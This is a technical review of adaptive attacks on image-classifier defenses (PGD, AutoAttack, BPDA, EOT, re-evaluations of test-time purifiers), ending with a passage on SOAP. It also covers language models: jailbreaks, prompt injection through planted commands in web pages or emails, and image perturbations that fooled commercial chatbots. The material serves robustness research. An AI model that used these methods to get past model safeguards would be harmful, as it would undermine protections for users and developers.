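# Adaptive attacks on test-time defenses in image classifiers, and what they imply for reasoning as a defense in language models

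## What are adversarial examples, test-time defenses and adaptive attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. For example, an attacker changes the pixels in a photo of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labels the photo "guacamole". Research on adversarial examples in neural networks grew rapidly from around 2013, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers.

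For most of that time the attacks did little practical harm. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, argue that this has changed with vision-language models, chatbots that accept images as well as text. Using a technique that dates from 2016, they computed perturbations on publicly available image encoders and submitted the altered pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify a person or accept a forbidden image, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models.

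### The perturbation budget and the adversarial risk

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of guacamole, and "guacamole" would then be the correct label. They set this limit, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon), small enough that the true label should stay the same.

The most common budget limits the largest change to any single value in the image, known as the ℓ∞ norm of the change. A digital image stores the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually take these numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

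The ℓ2 norm instead measures total change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. That is enough to change one of an image's 3,072 values by half its range, or all of them by a little over two levels each.

Real attackers aren't bound by a small perturbation budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the small-budget setting is highly limited but argue that it is still useful, because a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

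With the budget fixed, one can say exactly what a robust classifier should achieve. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on natural images, the loss being a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

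Here $x$ is an image drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The adversarial risk is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on an image, averaged over all images. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the share of images that some allowed perturbation can make $f$ misclassify, and the robust accuracy is the remaining share.

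### Why a failed attack proves little

Computing the "max" exactly is intractable in general (NP-hard even for networks with a single layer), so evaluators run an attack and report what it finds. Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 1,000 test images wrong under attack, giving a measured robust accuracy of 60%. The 400 failures are certain, but each of the other 600 images either has no adversarial example within the budget or has one that the attack missed, and the measurement doesn't show which. A better attack can only lower the figure, so any attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, but these bounds are often far below the true value.

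Ordinary test error has no such bias. It may be too high or too low by chance, and more test data brings it closer to the true value, but more images don't correct for a weak attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between true and measured adversarial risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack, and shows how wide it can be. PixelDefend, a defense that cleans images before classification, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 under its original type of evaluation, but less than 10% against the paper's stronger attack.

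Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Testing only with attacks that predate the defense is therefore not enough, since their inventors tuned them against other targets. The proper test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, with full knowledge of it and bound only by the stated limits, such as the budget. The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a replaceable key secret or draw fresh random numbers for each input, but should expect attackers to learn the method. In the strict form of this assumption, white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send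 inputs and observe outputs.

Testing a defense with an adaptive attack does not guarantee that the evaluation is sound. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers including such an attack rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented every one with existing techniques. A frequent mistake in the defense papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without reworking it for the new one.

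### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Most attacks on classifiers build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means computing how the loss responds to each weight and nudging the weights so that the loss falls. PGD holds the weights still and nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker

1. starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget around it;
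2. computes the gradient, that is, how the loss responds to each pixel value;
3. moves each value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss;
4. clips any value that has left the budget, or the valid range of an image, back to the nearest allowed value;
5. repeats from step 2, for anything from ten to a thousand rounds.

In symbols, one round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the clipping. The search depends on step 2. If part of a defense makes the gradient vanish, or makes it random or misleading, the search fails and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the model is robust. Researchers call such gradients obfuscated.

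PGD can fail even without a defense designed to block it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute the failures to using a fixed step size and cross-entropy, the standard training loss. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by a large constant makes it almost certain without changing any of its decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

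Croce and Hein's AutoAttack became the standard test suite. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size automatically when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. The evaluator doesn't need to tune any of them. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, and passing it does not guarantee that a defense is robust.

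### Adversarial training, the baseline

The formula for adversarial risk also leads to a training method, called adversarial training. At each step, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD against the current network and then updated the weights on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. Every other defense is compared with adversarial training because its results have held up. In the 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy at 8/255. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up, now lists it at 44.04%. A normally trained network on the same list has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

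Robust accuracy has improved since then, but the best model uses a very large network and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. This model, the top entry in a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack. Smaller adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy on clean images. The 2017 model, for example, classifies 87.14% of them correctly.

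### Defenses that act at inference

Adversarial training takes place before anyone uses the classifier. A test-time defense leaves the base model's training unchanged and changes the computation at inference, when a new image arrives. These defenses fall into four families, which designers often combine.

- Purification alters the image before the base model classifies it. One method adds random noise and then applies a network trained to remove noise, in the hope that the attacker's perturbation goes with it.
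- Model adaptation leaves the image as it is and adjusts the network for each input, for instance by adding small corrections to its internal activations.
- Detection adds a check that rejects suspicious images. The attacker now needs an image that fools the classifier and also passes the check.
- Randomized voting classifies several randomly altered copies of the image and takes the majority label or the average score.

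In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defenses that purify the image or adapt the model by running an iterative procedure for each input. The title calls these defenses "adaptive", but "iterative test-time defense" is a safer name because an adaptive attack is something different.

Test-time defenses are appealing because a defender can often add one to an existing classifier without retraining it. They can also respond to the particular perturbation in each image, whereas an adversarially trained network applies the same fixed function to every image. According to slides on the study by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, a defense that treats clean and attacked images differently might also avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Adapting a model at inference had already helped against natural damage to images, such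 as common corruptions.

However, inference with the nine defenses took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the base model alone. Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out that this extra computation might even become a strength if each unit the defender used forced the attacker to use more than one.

From the start, the RobustBench leaderboard has excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization loop at inference. Computing gradients back through such a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so an evaluator usually needs an attack built by hand for that one defense, which a leaderboard that scores every entry the same way cannot provide. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defenses of these kinds, unless they come with certificates, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They promised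 to lift the restrictions once a reliable standard evaluation existed.

Later results support their caution. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that AutoAttack overstated the robustness of a randomized defense, because simpler attacks that average over the randomness reduced its accuracy further. The leaderboard does include one of the nine iterative defenses, a network that solves a differential equation at inference. Its accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but adding perturbations computed on its base model cuts this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the base model without the defense.

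### Language models and the question of reasoning

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests and to follow users' instructions, and attackers target both behaviors. Zhang and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack that bypasses this safety training so that the model produces unsafe output. A prompt injection breaks the boundary between instructions and data. For example, an attacker plants a command in a web page or an email, and a model that was only supposed to summarize the text carries out the command. The attacker may write any text, with no limit ε, so evaluators report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal. As with images, a low rate may mean that the model is strong or that the attack is weak.

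Reasoning models are language models that write intermediate text, the reasoning chain, before they answer. A longer chain takes more computation and tends to improve answers to hard problems. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) proposed that longer reasoning also improves security. In their experiments on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, more reasoning lowered the success rate of a variety of attacks, in many cases toward zero, though they note important exceptions. They did no adversarial training for these tasks, and they added computation in the same way regardless of the form of the attack.

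Test-time defenses for images are promoted on the same grounds, because they need no retraining against the attack and do extra work on each input as it arrives. Follow-up studies already suggest that the benefit of reasoning is conditional. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) predicts larger gains for models that are robust to begin with, and *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the benefit reverses once the attacker has access to the reasoning chain. It remains open whether extra computation at inference improves robustness against an attacker who knows about it, which is the question adaptive attacks raised about the image defenses.

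## How does an attacker treat a defense and its base model as one classifier?

For an attacker who knows about a test-time defense, it doesn't matter where the defense ends and the base model begins. Let $D$ be the defense, a function that takes an image and returns a cleaned one, and let $f$ be the base model. The system that a user queries is

$$F(x) = f(D(x)),$$

which is a classifier like any other, with an image as input and a label as output. Defenses that adjust the network instead of the image fit the same description if one writes $F(x) = f_{\theta(x)}(x)$, where $\theta(x)$ stands for the settings that the defense chooses for image $x$. The attacker then has the same task as before, with $F$ in the place of $f$.

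### Attacking the base model alone

Designers of defenses have often run a different test. They compute adversarial examples against $f$, pass them through $D$ and count how often $f$ then recovers the correct label. This tests $D$ on the easy task of removing perturbations designed to fool $f$ alone. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops just across the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that random noise is often enough to change the label of an image so close to the boundary.

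A 2018 defense based on the sparse Fourier transform shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. It keeps only the strongest frequency components of an image, rebuilds the image from them and classifies the result. Its designers tested it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, against attackers who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. They ran adversarial examples for the base classifier through the compression step and reported over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels. That figure is implausible, since later work found that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression step as differentiable code, put it in front of the classifier and ran an existing attack on the combined function. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

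### The gradient of a long computation

To run PGD on $F$, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of $x$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L(F(x),y) = J_D(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}} L(f(\hat{x}),y), \qquad \hat{x}=D(x).$$

The first factor contains $J_D$, the Jacobian of the defense, a table of how much each pixel of the cleaned image changes in response to a small change in each input pixel. The second factor is the ordinary gradient of the base model, taken at the cleaned image $\hat{x}$. Standard machine-learning software computes both automatically if every operation in $D$ has a derivative.

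Many test-time defenses are loops, however. If $D$ repeats a step $g$ for $T$ rounds and produces $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ from $x_0 = x$, then

$$J_D(x) = J_g(x_{T-1})\,J_g(x_{T-2})\cdots J_g(x_0).$$

Writing out the loop in this way, or "unrolling" it, makes the defense resemble a very deep network. The gradient through it is a product of many factors, which rarely stays near 1. If every factor is 0.5, the product over fifty rounds is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the gradient vanishes. If every factor is 1.5, the product is about 6×10⁸, and the gradient explodes. Memory is also an obstacle, because the backward computation normally stores the intermediate results of every round.

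A gradient can be computed correctly and still be useless for optimization, and this problem also occurs outside defenses. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) describes it in recurrent neural networks, physics simulations and learned optimizers, and traces one common form of it to chaos in the iterated system.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image has a single pixel, with a value $x$ between −1 and 1. The base model's score is $f(u) = u$ and its label is the sign of the score, so the decision boundary is at 0. The purifier repeats

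$$x \leftarrow x + 0.5\,(x - x^3)$$

six times. Each round pulls positive values toward +1 and negative values toward −1, much as a real purifier pulls an image toward a typical one. One round has the derivative $1.5\,(1-x^2)$, which is 0 at −1 and +1, exactly where the purifier sends its inputs. Starting from $x = 0.5$, the derivative of the whole loop builds up as follows.

| Round | Value before the round | Derivative of the round | Product so far |
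|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.6875 | 0.791 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.8688 | 0.368 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.9753 | 0.0732 | 0.0240 |
| 5 | 0.99909 | 0.00272 | 6.5×10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0.9999988 | 3.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.4×10⁻¹⁰ |

An attacker who follows this gradient with a step size of 0.1 moves $x$ by 2.4×10⁻¹¹ per step. After a thousand steps $x$ is still 0.49999998, and the evaluator records that the image withstood the attack. But the purifier never changes the sign of its input, so $F$ gives the same label as the undefended $f$ everywhere and is no more robust. Any perturbation that takes $x$ from 0.5 to below 0 still succeeds.

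PGD for an ℓ∞ budget would still work here because it uses only the sign of the gradient, and 2.4×10⁻¹⁰ is positive. After a few more rounds of purification, though, the computer rounds the value to exactly 1, the next derivative is exactly 0, and PGD has no direction to follow.

One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined, a detector of adversarial images, had been evaluated by its designers with PGD code that mistakenly left out the sign step. The cross-entropy gradient is very small when a classifier is confident, often 10⁻⁵ or less, so their attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with that loss. It succeeded more than 32% of the time with another loss whose gradient varies less in size. Tramèr and colleagues normally see a gap of at most a few percentage points between the two losses.

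### Obfuscated gradients and the ICLR 2018 defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A typical cause is an operation such as rounding pixel values to a few levels, where a tiny change in the input changes nothing and the derivative is 0. Numerical instability can have the same effect.
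- Stochastic gradients occur when the defense makes random choices at inference. The gradient for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long loops like the one above.

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within the limits each defense had set for its attacker, their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, in part. They couldn't lower the reported robustness of the remaining two defenses, adversarial training and a variant of it.

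They also list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the perturbation. The one-dimensional example shows the last symptom, since the plain gradient attack fails at a budget of 2, which is enough to turn any input into any other.

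Designers sometimes misread these symptoms. The designers of a defense based on error-correcting codes, another of the thirteen, reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and cited the falling accuracy curve as crucial evidence against gradient masking. But at that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than always guessing one class. Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% figure as a sign that the designers' attack had failed. The defense's code applied a logarithm to values it had just squashed into the range from 0 to 1, and then another logarithm later, which made the gradients numerically unstable.

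### Backward pass differentiable approximation

For shattered gradients Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker needs a differentiable function $h$ that behaves roughly like the defense, and then

1. runs the real defense on the current image, $\hat{x} = D(x)$, and computes the loss $L(f(\hat{x}), y)$;
2. computes the base model's gradient at the cleaned image, $v = \nabla_{\hat{x}} L(f(\hat{x}), y)$;
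3. multiplies by the Jacobian of the stand-in instead of that of the defense, which gives $J_h(x)^{\top} v$;
4. uses the result as the gradient in a PGD step and returns to step 1 with the new image.

A purifier should return an image close to the one it received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, $h(x) = x$. Its Jacobian leaves $v$ unchanged, and the approximation becomes

$$\nabla_x L(f(D(x)),y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\,\big|_{u=D(x)}.$$

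The attacker cleans the image, works out how to change the cleaned image to fool the base model, and makes that change to the original.

In the one-dimensional example, the real purifier turns 0.5 into a value just below 1. The score $f(u) = u$ has derivative 1, so BPDA with an identity backward pass estimates the gradient with respect to $x$ as 1. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker moves from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and onward, reaching −0.1 on the sixth step. The purifier maps −0.1 to about −0.85, which flips the label. The size of the estimated gradient is wrong by a factor of several billion, but PGD uses only its direction, which is correct.

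BPDA uses the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack was either completely ineffective or many times less effective. Because its gradients are inexact, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

An attacker can also use stand-ins other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven broken defenses, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The jumps from 0 to 1 have no useful derivative, so in the backward pass Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a function that rises gradually from the same threshold. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), their attack cut the accuracy of the encoding alone from the 50% its designers had reported to 0%. The designers had also reported 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training.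 The attack cut this to 30%, clearly worse than adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the designers had trained the network on adversarial examples from their own, weaker attack.

### Expectation over transformation

Random choices need another technique. One of the ICLR defenses resizes each image to a random size and pads it with a border at random before classifying it. The attacker can't know the next draw but does know the distribution, and can aim to fool the classifier on average. The method, expectation over transformation or EOT, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), where its purpose was to make adversarial examples that keep working when the camera's angle changes. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so

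$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y),$$

where each $t_i$ is one random draw of the transformation. In each round of PGD the attacker

1. draws $n$ fresh transformations;
2. computes a gradient through each transformation and the classifier;
3. averages the $n$ gradients and takes one step.

The designers of the resizing defense tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of random patterns, and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation had adapted to the fixed set and failed on new patterns. They drew new patterns at every step, using EOT, and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of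 ten. They also argue that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes longer, such as ten seconds instead of one.

Many purifiers are both random and hard to differentiate, and against these an attacker can use both techniques at once. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the formula. The attacker purifies the same image $H$ times, obtains the copies $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_H$ and computes

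$$\Delta(x,y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_{\hat{x}_h} L\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_j),\,y\right).$$

The inner sum averages the classifier's scores over the copies, as a voting defense would. The outer sum averages the gradients and applies them directly to $x$, which treats the defense as the identity in the backward pass. *Stochastic Security* called this combination the strongest known attack on defenses that preprocess the input. It is still common. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification defense, reports its robust accuracy under 20 steps of identity BPDA, once with a fixed random seed and once with 10 EOT samples per step.

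### When BPDA and EOT approximate badly

BPDA with an identity backward pass relies on the cleaned image changing in roughly the same direction as the input. A defense can easily break this condition without becoming more robust. Suppose $D$ turns every photo into its negative and the designer trains the base model on negatives. Making an input pixel brighter makes the cleaned pixel darker, so identity BPDA pushes every pixel the wrong way. An attacker who notices this can fix the attack by putting a minus sign in the backward pass.

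Withstanding BPDA is therefore limited evidence that a defense is robust. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) presents preprocessing steps that deliberately move the image far from the original, and argues that this large gap invalidates BPDA's assumption. Three of the defenses it tested were particularly effective against BPDA. The paper attributes this to randomization, and an attack that uses one random draw per step is weak against any randomized defense. The paper tests BPDA with EOT separately. Even so, if BPDA fails with the identity function standing in for the preprocessing, that shows only that this one approximation is bad.

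An attack can also work when its assumption is false. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, deletes a random share of an image's pixels and fills the gaps with an estimate. Tramèr and colleagues found that for one version the estimate was so poor that the output was roughly the image with those pixels missing. Identity BPDA with EOT still reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. Applying BPDA only to the filling step, in theory a closer approximation, made the attack slightly weaker.

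The problem is more serious for defenses with many iterations, where Croce, Gowal and colleagues warn that the identity can be a poor approximation. One of the nine iterative defenses they evaluated had a reported robust accuracy of 69.71% under identity BPDA with EOT. Every operation in its loop was differentiable, so they computed the real gradients, combined them with EOT and measured 33.7%. When the real gradient is unusable, they suggest trying other backward passes, such as averaging the base model's gradients over the loop's intermediate images instead of using only the last one.

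A more elaborate stand-in for a transformation can make an attack weaker. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* describes an attack that trains a small network to imitate each image transformation and uses these networks in the backward pass. This attack was weaker than one that treated all transformations as the identity. The paper offers three possible explanations: some transformations are hard to imitate, training may have stopped at a poor solution, and the networks were trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. It advises designers of such defenses to use only differentiable transformations, so that evaluators don't need BPDA.

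For purifiers built on diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps, attackers choose between three backward passes.

- The identity is cheap. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses it because exact gradients take too much time and memory, and acknowledges that this ignores the effect of purification on the gradient.
- A coarser copy of the purifier is a compromise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) makes each denoising step five times larger for one such defense, so that the shorter loop fits in memory and the attacker can differentiate through it.
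- The full gradient is possible if the attacker recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. This trades memory for time.

*ADBM* (2024) criticizes earlier uses of the last two. The coarser copy doesn't give the full gradient, and an evaluation that did compute the full gradient used too few attack steps or too few EOT samples. When a defense is slow, an evaluator with a fixed computing budget has to give up either the full gradient or some of the steps or samples.

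EOT approximates badly when $n$ is too small, and the number of samples needed varies widely between defenses. Athalye and colleagues needed only 10 samples per step to reduce the accuracy of a defense that randomly switches off neurons to 0%. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a randomized defense with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. At a budget of 1/255, going from 5 to 20 samples lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 percentage points, of which only 1.06 came from going from 10 to 20. At 8/255, the total drop was about 19 points, of which 6.34 came from that last step. Accuracy was still falling, so even the figure for 20 samples is probably too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which computes perturbations on one purifier and applies them to other defenses, found a large gain from 1 to 5 samples but only a marginal one from 5 to 10, at a much longer running time. An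 evaluator therefore has to raise the number of samples until the measured accuracy stops falling.

Athalye and colleagues describe a third technique, reparameterization, which avoids the loop. The attacker searches only among images that the defense leaves unchanged, by writing $x = h(z)$ with a differentiable $h$ such that $D(h(z)) = h(z)$ and optimizing over $z$. The gradient therefore never passes through $D$. However, these images may lie farther from the starting point than the nearest adversarial example does. In the one-dimensional case, the purifier leaves −1 unchanged, but −1 is 1.5 away from the starting point, while a perturbation just over 0.5 is enough.

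### Why the designers' own adaptive attacks fell short

By 2020 BPDA and EOT were standard tools, and the designers of most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had run adaptive attacks themselves. Some of these defenses change how the network is trained, and others change the computation at inference. Tramèr and colleagues describe the remaining problem as methodological. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the defenses. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 for all of them except the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

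| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under designers' attack | Accuracy under new attack | What the designers' attack lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients valid beyond a tiny neighborhood |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% | Numerically stable gradients |
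| Diverse ensemble | Trains several networks to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% | Enough steps, large enough steps |
| Mixup inference | Averages scores over blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging of gradients at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and fills them in | 50% | 32% | Averaging over the random deletions |

Breaking the diverse ensemble required no special attack. Its designers had run PGD and two close relatives for only 10 iterations. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, and more iterations made no difference. Three random restarts lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a clearly misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original, lowered it to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions. The designers'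 many attacks had given little extra assurance because most of them worked in the same way.

The original evaluation of mixup inference averaged over the defense's randomness at the wrong point in the attack. According to its source code, the designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, each of which worked poorly. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the base model without the defense, so the defense contributed almost nothing. There was already a warning sign in the original results, since for one model the adaptive attack did hardly better than an attack that ignored the defense.

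Tramèr and colleagues also compared $F$ and $f$ for ME-Net. They attacked the version without adversarial training, then removed the preprocessing and attacked its classifier alone. They couldn't get the classifier below 10% accuracy, although ordinary networks fall to 0%. Training on images with missing pixels had apparently made the network itself slightly robust, so part of the robustness that seemed to come from preprocessing at inference came from training. But the version with adversarial training had only 32% accuracy under attack, below the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been too weak.

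Other designers tested their defense with an attack that optimized the wrong quantity. The defense trains a separate network for each class to score how well an image fits that class. The designers' attack on one version raised the highest score among the wrong classes. An attacker can do that by raising all scores equally, which leaves the predicted label unchanged, so even a perfect optimizer with an unlimited budget might fail. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. They replaced it with one that targets a particular wrong class and tried each in turn, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

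They had expected this defense to hold because it was simple and its evaluation looked careful. They give three reasons for stopping at 37% accuracy. The defense showed no sign of gradient masking, their own attack was simple enough to leave little room for errors, and doubling the PGD steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still call the figure empirical because the defense has no certificate.

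Tramèr and colleagues doubt that an automated test can replace hand-built attacks. AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied, but it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. They also state an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that blocks it.

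## What happened to defenses that optimize at test time?

Many defenses that run an optimization for every image appeared around 2021, soon after Tramèr and colleagues showed how often designers' own adaptive attacks fall short. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-examined nine of these defenses in an ICML 2022 paper. The designers of eight had reported robust accuracies between 51% and 79% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Croce and colleagues tested the ninth at 2/255, where it had done best against PGD.

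### Threat model and results

The attacker in the study has white-box access. They know which optimization the defense runs and have the parameters of the classifier and any auxiliary network, but can't predict the random numbers the defense will draw. If a defense processes images in batches, the attacker may control one image or all of them. Where a paper or its code clearly specified a threat model, Croce and colleagues used it. They measured most results on 1,000 test images.

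Most of their attacks start from APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, and add BPDA, EOT or both where the defense requires them. The table lists the defenses by inference time relative to the base model, as measured in the evaluation. These ratios would change with other hardware or network sizes.

| Defense | What it computes for each image | Inference cost | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Base model alone |
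|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves a differential equation that moves the network's features toward a stable point | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | Changes pixels in one step so that a second network rates the image as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary layer | Changes pixels to raise confidence in the base model's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | Changes pixels to lower a second network's estimate that the image is adversarial | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
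| HD | Changes pixels to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| CLC-NN (budget 2/255) | Adds corrections to activations so that they resemble those of clean images | 59× | 34.5% (re-run) | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | Adds noise, then moves pixels in the direction a denoising network gives | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purifier | Changes pixels so that altered copies of the image get similar features | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
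| SOAP | Changes pixels so that two views of the image get the same scores | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Every reported figure was too high, by about 5 to 52 percentage points. No single attack was best against all nine defenses, and four of the defenses are examples of the different ways the original evaluations went wrong.

### SOAP: gradients from the intermediate images

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a network to do two things at once, namely to classify images and to give the same scores to two altered copies of one image. The second task needs no correct label, so the defense can still use it at inference. A perturbation that misleads the classifier should also make the scores for the two copies disagree, and removing the disagreement should bring back the right label. In the version that Croce and colleagues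 attacked, the defense

1. makes a flipped and cropped copy of the incoming image;
2. changes the pixels in five gradient steps so that the scores for the image and its copy move closer together;
3. repeats this with eleven different limits on the size of the change and keeps the result with the least disagreement;
4. classifies that result.

Shi and colleagues called the extra computation at inference "practically negligible per sample", but it comes to 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

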